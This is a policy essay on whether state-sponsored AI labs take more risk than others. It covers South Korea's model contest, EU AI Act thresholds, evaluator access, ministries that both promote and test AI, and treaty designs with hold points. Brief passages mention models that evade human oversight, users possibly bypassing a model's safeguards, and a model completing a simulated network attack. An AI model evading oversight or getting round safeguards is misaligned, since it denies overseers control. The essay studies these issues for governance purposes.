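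The benchmark points also included 25 for an index run by the company Artificial Analysis. Motif scored 47 on that index, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG AI Research (31), but finished last overall. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The result is arithmetically possible because a team could lead by 4 points on benchmarks and trail by as much as 7.4 on the other two parts.

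Nobody outside the ministry can check whether that happened, because the ministry withheld the itemised scores. A vice-minister said that publishing them might invite misinterpretation or harm a company unfairly. The scores helped decide a substantial award of public money, since each surviving team gets the use of chips worth about 40 billion won for six months. The ministry did ask Artificial Analysis to investigate the suspicion that teams had tuned their models to the benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

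The teams have worked fast. According to CNAS, SK Telecom trained its first contest model, A.X K1, in 73 days, within a project of about four months. That model had 519 billion parameters, and the version for the second round had 688 billion. LG's models grew from 236 billion to 750 billion. Lim Woo-hyung, who helps lead LG AI Research, said this growth was unavoidable if LG was to compete with the world's leading models (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). Any safety testing had to fit into the same months, but no published evidence shows that a team skipped a test to meet the ministry's deadline.

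The ministry also now expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, rather than by the end of 2026 as first planned. Its larger problem is that the target rises as better models come out. A team could reach 95 per cent of the best model's performance in August and fall below that level by February without its own model getting any worse.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, admitted in August that the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". By late September the ministry was reviewing the whole project. It has since decided to finish the contest and start a separate 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) frontier programme in March 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) connects the change to the arrival of Claude Mythos. Bae said the new programme would help to counter cybersecurity threats.

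Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubted that anyone would use the contest's model if the frontier programme produced a better one. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, pointed out that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began. Both criticisms concern programme risk. The sponsor discussed its doubts in public about 15 months after the launch, but that debate was about whether the models were good enough and hardly touched on their safety.

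### What the labs promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to state which severe risks it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

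Mistral, Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, all signed. Naver and G42 published frameworks by the deadline. Naver's record did not help its subsidiary Naver Cloud in South Korea's contest, where the ministry asked how independent the subsidiary's model was.

Mistral had not published a full framework 16 months after the deadline. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, urged the company to publish one. The institute had asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

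| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Mistral is the only company in the earlier comparison of sovereign labs that the panel graded. Its score partly reflects what it did not disclose, because the panel relied on public documents and a survey that Mistral did not return. The panel also considered evidence only up to 3 June, four months before Large 4 appeared.

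The panel graded companies on their plans for existential safety, meaning protection against risks to humanity as a whole. Mistral's leaders tend to play down these risks. Chatham House notes that the company has criticised a "religious" obsession with human-level AI while promoting itself as a frontier developer. But Mistral also got Fs for risk assessment and current harms, so its leaders' views on existential risk cannot explain the whole result.

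State favour does not explain the failing grades either, because xAI, a private American company, also failed. Nobody has graded enough sovereign labs for a fair comparison.

LG AI Research reports that K-EXAONE 2.0 averaged 94.6 on two safety benchmarks, against 89.0 for Qwen3.5, 71.3 for GLM-5.1 and 65.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro Max, all Chinese models. One benchmark tests whether answers comply with Korean and international safety standards, and the other covers geopolitically sensitive subjects. A high score is some evidence that the model behaves well in ordinary use, but little evidence about whether a determined user could get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which Seoul-style frameworks are mainly meant to prevent.

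### Europe's rules and a French champion

The European Union's AI Act has more force than the Seoul promises. A code of practice explains how companies can comply, and Mistral signed it in 2025. The strictest part applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers of these models must assess and reduce "systemic risks".

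A standard estimate of training computation multiplies three numbers:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

"Parameters in use" matters because many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A.X K1 uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which gives 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European threshold. The same calculation for the largest version of Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

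Large 4 uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters, according to Mistral, so it would exceed the threshold if the company trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens. The strictest duties are therefore likely not to apply to many sovereign models, even if their developers offer them in Europe, though the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

Signatories with models above the threshold must give their safety frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to reduce systemic risks. Mistral could therefore have satisfied the code with a document the public has never seen, whereas the Seoul commitments included publishing it. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so its willingness to penalise a European champion is largely untested.

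In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding requirements for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. They argued for self-regulation so that European companies could compete. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that France had proposed regulating such models 18 months earlier, and connects the reversal to Mistral. Cédric O, a co-founder of the company and a former digital minister under Macron, had warned that the costs of the Act "could kill Mistral".

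This is the best evidence that sponsorship has affected how much risk a government will accept from a sovereign AI lab. It is circumstantial, since much richer companies also lobbied for lighter rules. France lost most of the argument, because the final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models.

### Who can look inside

Open weights let any competent researcher test a model without the developer's permission. Apertus also comes with its training data and code. Mistral is less open about how it builds its models. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found the weights of Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, but no training code or datasheet describing the data.

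This kind of inspection comes late. Mistral began offering Large 4 through its own servers on 6 October 2026 and released the weights about three weeks later. Until then, it could have corrected or withdrawn the model if users had found something dangerous. After the release, it could publish a better version but could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Mistral advertises Large 4 for defending computer networks, and some of the same skills are useful for attacking them.

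The leading private labs keep their weights secret but have begun to give some outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

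An assessor inside a company can see models before release, internal incidents and the arguments over whether to release them, none of which are visible to someone who only downloads the weights. No sovereign lab is known to have given outsiders access like METR's, although a lab with a few dozen researchers and a model well behind the frontier has less for them to examine.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a dangerous limit. It also wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's safety advisers.

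Governments can also inspect models. Five American developers let a Commerce Department centre test models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a new OpenAI model on a simulated company network before the model's public release. In two of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-stage attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026).

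South Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, all of them after release. Money Today found that the institute had no legal channel for receiving models earlier, and the science ministry would not say whether it planned to create one. The ministry defended its record by pointing out that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models. But the institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists concerns that include help with chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, and if such an ability is discovered only after the weights are public, it is too late to contain it.

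The United States may leave a similar gap. At a White House meeting in August 2026, officials and companies discussed giving the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced closed models but excluding open-weight models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so the case for testing it beforehand is stronger.

### One ministry, two jobs

South Korea's science ministry runs the national contest and is also responsible for the safety institute. The United States ended a similar combination of promotion and safety oversight for nuclear power in 1975. One difference is that most AI safety institutes test and advise but cannot forbid a release.

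The institute's first published evaluation shows how the two jobs can mix. In December 2025 the ministry announced that a model from the Korean company Kakao had scored higher on safety than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 (MLex, *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*, 2025). Both foreign models were well over a year old. The scores may be accurate, and there is no evidence that the ministry has suppressed a bad result. But it presented a safety test partly as a national success, and if it keeps doing so, it will find it harder to announce that a Korean model has failed.

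Other countries have similar arrangements. India's technology ministry supports Sarvam and set up the country's safety institute under the same programme. Japan's economy ministry, the successor to MITI, subsidises AI developers and oversees the agency that houses the Japanese institute. In the United States, the Commerce Department houses the testing centre and issued the June export order. Kraus notes that when the department renamed the centre in 2025, it added the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

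Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for both testing AI for safety and supporting British AI companies. In February 2025, the government renamed the department's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its priorities. Later that year, it promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit in the same department to back British companies. The institute's narrower remit still covers the most dangerous AI capabilities, and its tests of OpenAI's models suggest that it takes them seriously.

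We can learn little about the conflict of interest from those tests, because OpenAI is American and a British minister loses nothing when its model performs alarmingly. Chatham House considers a fully home-grown British AI industry unrealistic, so the institute may seldom have to judge a national champion at the frontier. If the unit does back a company that reaches the frontier, the same secretary of state will be responsible for both the investment and the people testing the model.

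## How far does the history apply to sovereign AI labs?

The history of state-backed aircraft, computers and reactors suggests an argument that sovereign AI labs will be less careful than other developers:

1. Governments find it costly to stop a project on which they have staked their prestige.
2. When stopping is costly, people become less willing to report bad news or act on it.
3. Sovereign AI labs have sponsors with prestige at stake.
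4. Sovereign AI labs will therefore tend to accept more risk than other developers.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true of a particular lab, and the three were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 51 per cent.

### Are the premises true?

Concorde is the best evidence for the first premise, but Britain could leave Airbus, another joint project with France, because no treaty required it to stay. The terms of exit therefore matter at least as much as prestige. Few sovereign AI labs are backed by a treaty. South Korea's science ministry has already dropped several teams from its national contest, which is easier when a sponsor still has other teams to support.

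The second premise is less certain. Ministers heard plenty of bad news about Concorde's cost and sales but had difficulty acting on it. Technical warnings, such as those about the R101's gasbags and Horizon's code, reached them less reliably. One explanation is that finance ministries had their own reasons to pass on bad forecasts, while technical warnings had to go through the managers responsible for the faults. If so, an AI lab's sponsor will probably hear about a budget overrun sooner than about a dangerous model.

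Sponsors differ in how much prestige they have at stake. South Korea's science ministry and President Macron have publicly championed their countries' AI developers, but no minister's career is known to depend on Switzerland's Apertus model.

The conclusion compares sovereign labs with other developers, so it doesn't follow from the three premises alone, even if they are all true. Private labs race too, and several leading American ones have weakened or dropped their promises to pause. State money can also relieve commercial pressure, as it did in Chinese state mines when the government paid for safety equipment. Private money can bring that pressure into a public project. *CERN for AI*, published in September 2024 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), warns that some corporate partners might sacrifice trustworthiness to develop AI faster.

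In *The Moonshot*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) expects a publicly funded lab to have less need to win consumers, and so less reason to build addictive products. But he thinks that a new frontier model would help its owner for only about three months, and that a project that misses the frontier is not worth pursuing. A lab that believed this would have as strong a reason to hurry as any private company.

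Most of today's sovereign labs trail the frontier and add little risk of misuse, so the argument matters less for them than for a project like Leicht's, which would fail by its own standard if it stayed behind.

### How AI differs from aircraft

Concorde's sponsors needed airworthiness authorities to certify the aircraft before it could carry passengers. Neither Europe nor the United States requires a comparable certificate for an AI model. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) noted in *Building CERN for AI* that the most advanced safety frameworks were voluntary and came from the companies developing the models. The European Union's rules are now binding for the largest models, but developers still do not have to wait for an authority's approval before releasing them.

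AI also changes faster than aircraft did. British officials had twenty years to study the safety of supersonic airliners before Concorde carried paying passengers. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the decades it takes to develop an aircraft with the quarterly releases of AI companies. Regulators have much less time to learn what to test. This gives more reason to worry about sponsors, because a sponsor that wants an early release may not need anyone else's permission.

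After the 2000 crash, the authorities grounded Concorde and engineers lined its fuel tanks. A developer can do something similar with a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026. But a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Petropoulos and colleagues propose publishing the weights of less capable models, licensing those of riskier ones to approved firms, and keeping the most dangerous models on the institution's own servers. The lab could then still withdraw the most dangerous models.

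Rare failures should come to light sooner in a popular chatbot than they did in Concorde, because the chatbot handles more conversations in a day than Concorde ever made flights. But a national model may not be popular. Tan and colleagues put the share of Mistral's chatbot at less than 4 per cent of the French market in mid-2025. Rare failures will come to light more slowly in a model with few users, as they did in Concorde.

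### The comparison with oil

Oil is another parallel, because governments have long wanted to control it for the sake of independence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's sellers of "sovereign" AI with the American and British companies that ran Middle Eastern oil fields in the twentieth century. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership, and the chipmaker Nvidia uses the same word for its deals with governments. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated the government's royalties with complicated formulas, which helped the company manage disputes without giving up control.

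New contracts in the 1970s gave the producing countries more formal power, but a government that could not examine a company's operations might still have only "token authority" over it. Similarly, a ministry could own an AI lab's chips but be unable to tell whether the lab's model was dangerous, particularly if the suppliers had also trained the local engineers. Nvidia, for example, has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India.

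Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel is imperfect, because the oil companies wanted a resource that the host countries already had, whereas AI companies are selling one. They also study the period before governments took over the oil companies. Comparing accidents before and after those takeovers would better test whether state control affects safety. Their history does support giving a sponsor, or someone acting for it, enough access and expertise to check what a lab tells it.

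### What nationalisation would change

Governments can also gain control of private labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) treats nationalisation as the most extreme of several measures. A government might first require labs to report on their models and submit them for testing. It could then restrict releases or decide who may use a model, and later bring labs into classified work. Nationalisation would probably follow only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

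The article describes the United States as already engaged in "soft nationalization". China has more power over its companies, but taking over a lab might drive away the researchers who make it useful. Beijing can steer labs through public contracts, access to computing power and administrative instructions while leaving them privately owned.

State control could make a dangerous release easier to stop, but it could also remove a check on the state. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A government-owned lab would find it much harder to refuse. If the armed forces came to depend on the lab's models, the government would be their owner, customer and safety judge, much as the Air Ministry was for the R101.

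The Fable 5 dispute also shows why the power to stop a release needs clear rules. Amazon's cloud business reportedly told officials that users might be able to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was limited. The government did not publish its evidence or any specifics, so outsiders could not tell whether the order had prevented serious harm or shut down a useful model for little reason.

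### Three plans for a shared lab

Several proposals would have countries build a lab together, because few could afford to compete at the frontier alone.

Tan and colleagues want to combine existing national labs and companies into a "Public AI Company", starting with as few as two. Leicht proposes a coalition led by the European Union, Canada and Australia, which would cost about $500 billion over four years. He means this as a serious plan, but also to show why governments will probably never attempt it. For now, he favours negotiating access to American models. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a public research institution modelled partly on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would cost €30 billion to €35 billion for the first three years.

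| | Tan and colleagues | Leicht | Petropoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Independent audits, suggested for members run as public utilities | Government envoys pass on concerns, with no stated power to halt | A safety framework, audited by experts; member countries approve major releases |
| Exit | Milestones, and a planned shutdown if the company fails | A member that leaves loses what it has paid in | CERN's minimum commitment of seven years as a model |
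| Deadlines | A first product after three months | A frontier model after about two years, if all goes well | Research programmes lasting five to seven years |
| Publication | Cost data | No rule stated | Safety assessments and parts of internal audits |

Tan and colleagues include the clearest provision for ending a project, but it applies if the company "does not scale or deliver". This tests for programme risk, so it would not end a project that met every milestone with a popular but dangerous model.

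Leicht gives the most detailed budget, allotting $275 billion to $300 billion to chips and data centres, about $65 billion to staff, and about $80 billion to measures to limit political opposition. These items add up to roughly the $500 billion total. None is specifically for safety testing, although the staff budget could cover some. The envoys, whom Leicht calls "czars", would tell the lab when it was about to breach a government's firm requirements, and tell governments when they were getting in the lab's way.

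The CFG blueprint covers safety in the most detail. One expert board would audit how the lab followed its safety framework and advise on releases. Another would examine whether the institution was keeping to its mission, and management could not interfere with the board's findings. The blueprint would also protect whistleblowers, and it treats hiding information without a security reason as grounds for ending a research programme.

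Its weakness is that a board of the countries paying for the lab would make the final decision on major releases. This board would also choose the first members of both expert boards and would have no formal outside oversight. The Tu-144 had a similar problem, since the chief designer and two deputy ministers approved its flights.

Hoos and Irgens, board members of the European AI research confederation CAIRNE, point out that each country sends both a scientific and a political delegate to CERN's governing body. Petropoulos and colleagues chose political representatives for their board, arguing that one that looked neutral would only hide political influence. They may be right about the influence, but pairing each politician with a scientist would at least give someone with technical knowledge a say in decisions.

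### Can a project bind its members and still stop?

Leicht expects the United States to try to break up the coalition, perhaps by offering one member data centres and an exemption from export controls to leave. If that country could also recover its money, the others might lose confidence and follow, so he wants contributions that members cannot take back.

The British MPs who audited Concorde complained of almost the opposite problem, a commitment to complete the whole project without break points. A lab built to Leicht's plan could end up in the same position. But he is worried about a single member leaving, while the MPs were worried that the sponsors had no planned opportunity to stop. A treaty could deal with both by separating three powers:

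- **Withdrawal:** each member pays into a common fund at the start, and a country that leaves alone gets nothing back.
- **Ending the project:** at fixed stages the members vote on whether to continue. If a large enough majority votes to stop, they share out the unspent money after paying the costs of closing.
- **Halting the work:** a separate safety authority can stop a training run or a release at any time, while the fund goes on paying the staff.

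Suppose the fund holds $500 billion, of which one country contributed $50 billion, and the lab has spent $250 billion. If the country leaves on its own, it loses its entire contribution. If members with two-thirds of the votes end the project, it gets back $25 billion, less its share of the closing costs. Under these rules, an outside power would have to win over a large part of the coalition to break it up, but the members could still vote to end a failing project.

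The size of the majority needed to end a joint project matters. Article 24 of the ITER Agreement allows the parties to ITER, an international fusion experiment in southern France, to terminate the treaty only if they all agree. Under a rule like that, Britain could not have ended Concorde in 1974, when France refused to abandon it. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest requiring a weighted supermajority for major decisions, which would prevent a single country from forcing the rest to continue.

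ITER is a better model for the power to halt work. In November 2013 the French nuclear regulator, ASN, set a "hold point" before welding together the first two sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, a step that could not easily be undone. ITER expected permission to proceed on 1 February 2022. A week earlier, ASN wrote that it could not yet give permission, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*.

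In its annual report, ASN said it wanted a new file covering, among other things, vessel sections with the wrong dimensions and limits on radiation exposure. ITER's *Tokamak assembly hold point* calls such requests a normal part of building the first machine of its kind. Work on ITER continued because the regulator had stopped only one step.

The delay may also have saved money. ITER later found that it had to repair pipes on the thermal shield. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* reports the decision to remove a section already in place, and ITER's head, Pietro Barabaschi, said there was "no other solution". Removing the section would presumably have been harder after welding.

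An outside regulator can be flexible. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) reports that ASN's successor agreed to exempt the vessel from pressure rules derived from ordinary nuclear reactors.

An AI lab's most obvious hold point is before it publishes a model's weights, because publication is irreversible. It might also need hold points before it begins a very large training run or lets a new model work inside the organisation. Leicht expects AI agents to outnumber human workers at frontier labs in 2027, so a dangerous model could do harm well before the public could use it.

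If Leicht's spending on staff, chips and data centres is spread evenly over four years, halting all work would waste about $7 billion a month. Blocking a single release would cost much less, because researchers could keep using the chips for other work. The safety authority would still come under heavy pressure to give way, and would need a budget and leaders that the lab's sponsors could not easily remove.

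### What four safeguards would cost

Break points, at which sponsors can withdraw, make it harder to recruit staff and partners, who may not want to join a project that could end in two years. Leicht thinks the founders would each need guaranteed pay of hundreds of millions of dollars even without that uncertainty. The early Airbus agreement is the best evidence that break points can still be worthwhile, since it let Britain leave without ending the project. But they help only if the sponsors can do without the product. The governments buying the A400M could have withdrawn when it ran late, but they needed the aircraft and paid more instead. A country cut off from foreign AI models might also pay more rather than withdraw.

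A regulator outside the sponsoring ministry would cost little compared with the lab. CFG's first report assumes that the lab's staff will cost an average of €500,000 a year per person. At that rate, 200 specialists would cost €100 million a year, about 1 per cent of the lab's planned spending. Finding them would be harder, because Leicht would pay senior researchers $5 million to $8 million a year.

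Tan and colleagues suggest paying for safety audits with a small charge on revenue. A charge of 0.5 per cent would raise only €500,000 from a young lab earning €100 million, enough for one specialist, so the sponsors would have to provide the money at first. ITER's hold point and the Tsuruga 2 decision in Japan support this safeguard, because in both cases a regulator held back a project that governments wanted. The reviews would also cause delays, some unnecessary.

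**Outside inspectors who are allowed to publish their findings** could expose trade secrets or security flaws, and a critical report could help opponents end a lab's funding. The main precedent is the inspection of Huawei's equipment in Britain, where the inspectors did the work with a staff of 38. Britain did not sponsor Huawei, and a coalition might likewise choose inspectors from countries that neither fund nor host the lab. The lab could ask them to remove details that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to suppress their conclusions. The inspectors in Britain reported serious problems year after year, so publication alone may not be enough, and someone with the power to halt the work has to read the reports.

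**Protected incident reporting** probably has the smallest drawbacks of the four, the main one being that some careless people escape punishment. The American scheme for pilots is the main evidence for it, and Horizon shows what can happen when nobody independent compares the reports. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a unit to collect reports of AI incidents, separate from regulators so that companies have less reason to hide their mistakes. But it places the unit inside the new lab, so private companies would be reporting their failures to a competitor, and the lab's own staff to their employer. The American scheme avoids both problems because pilots report to NASA, which does not run an airline.
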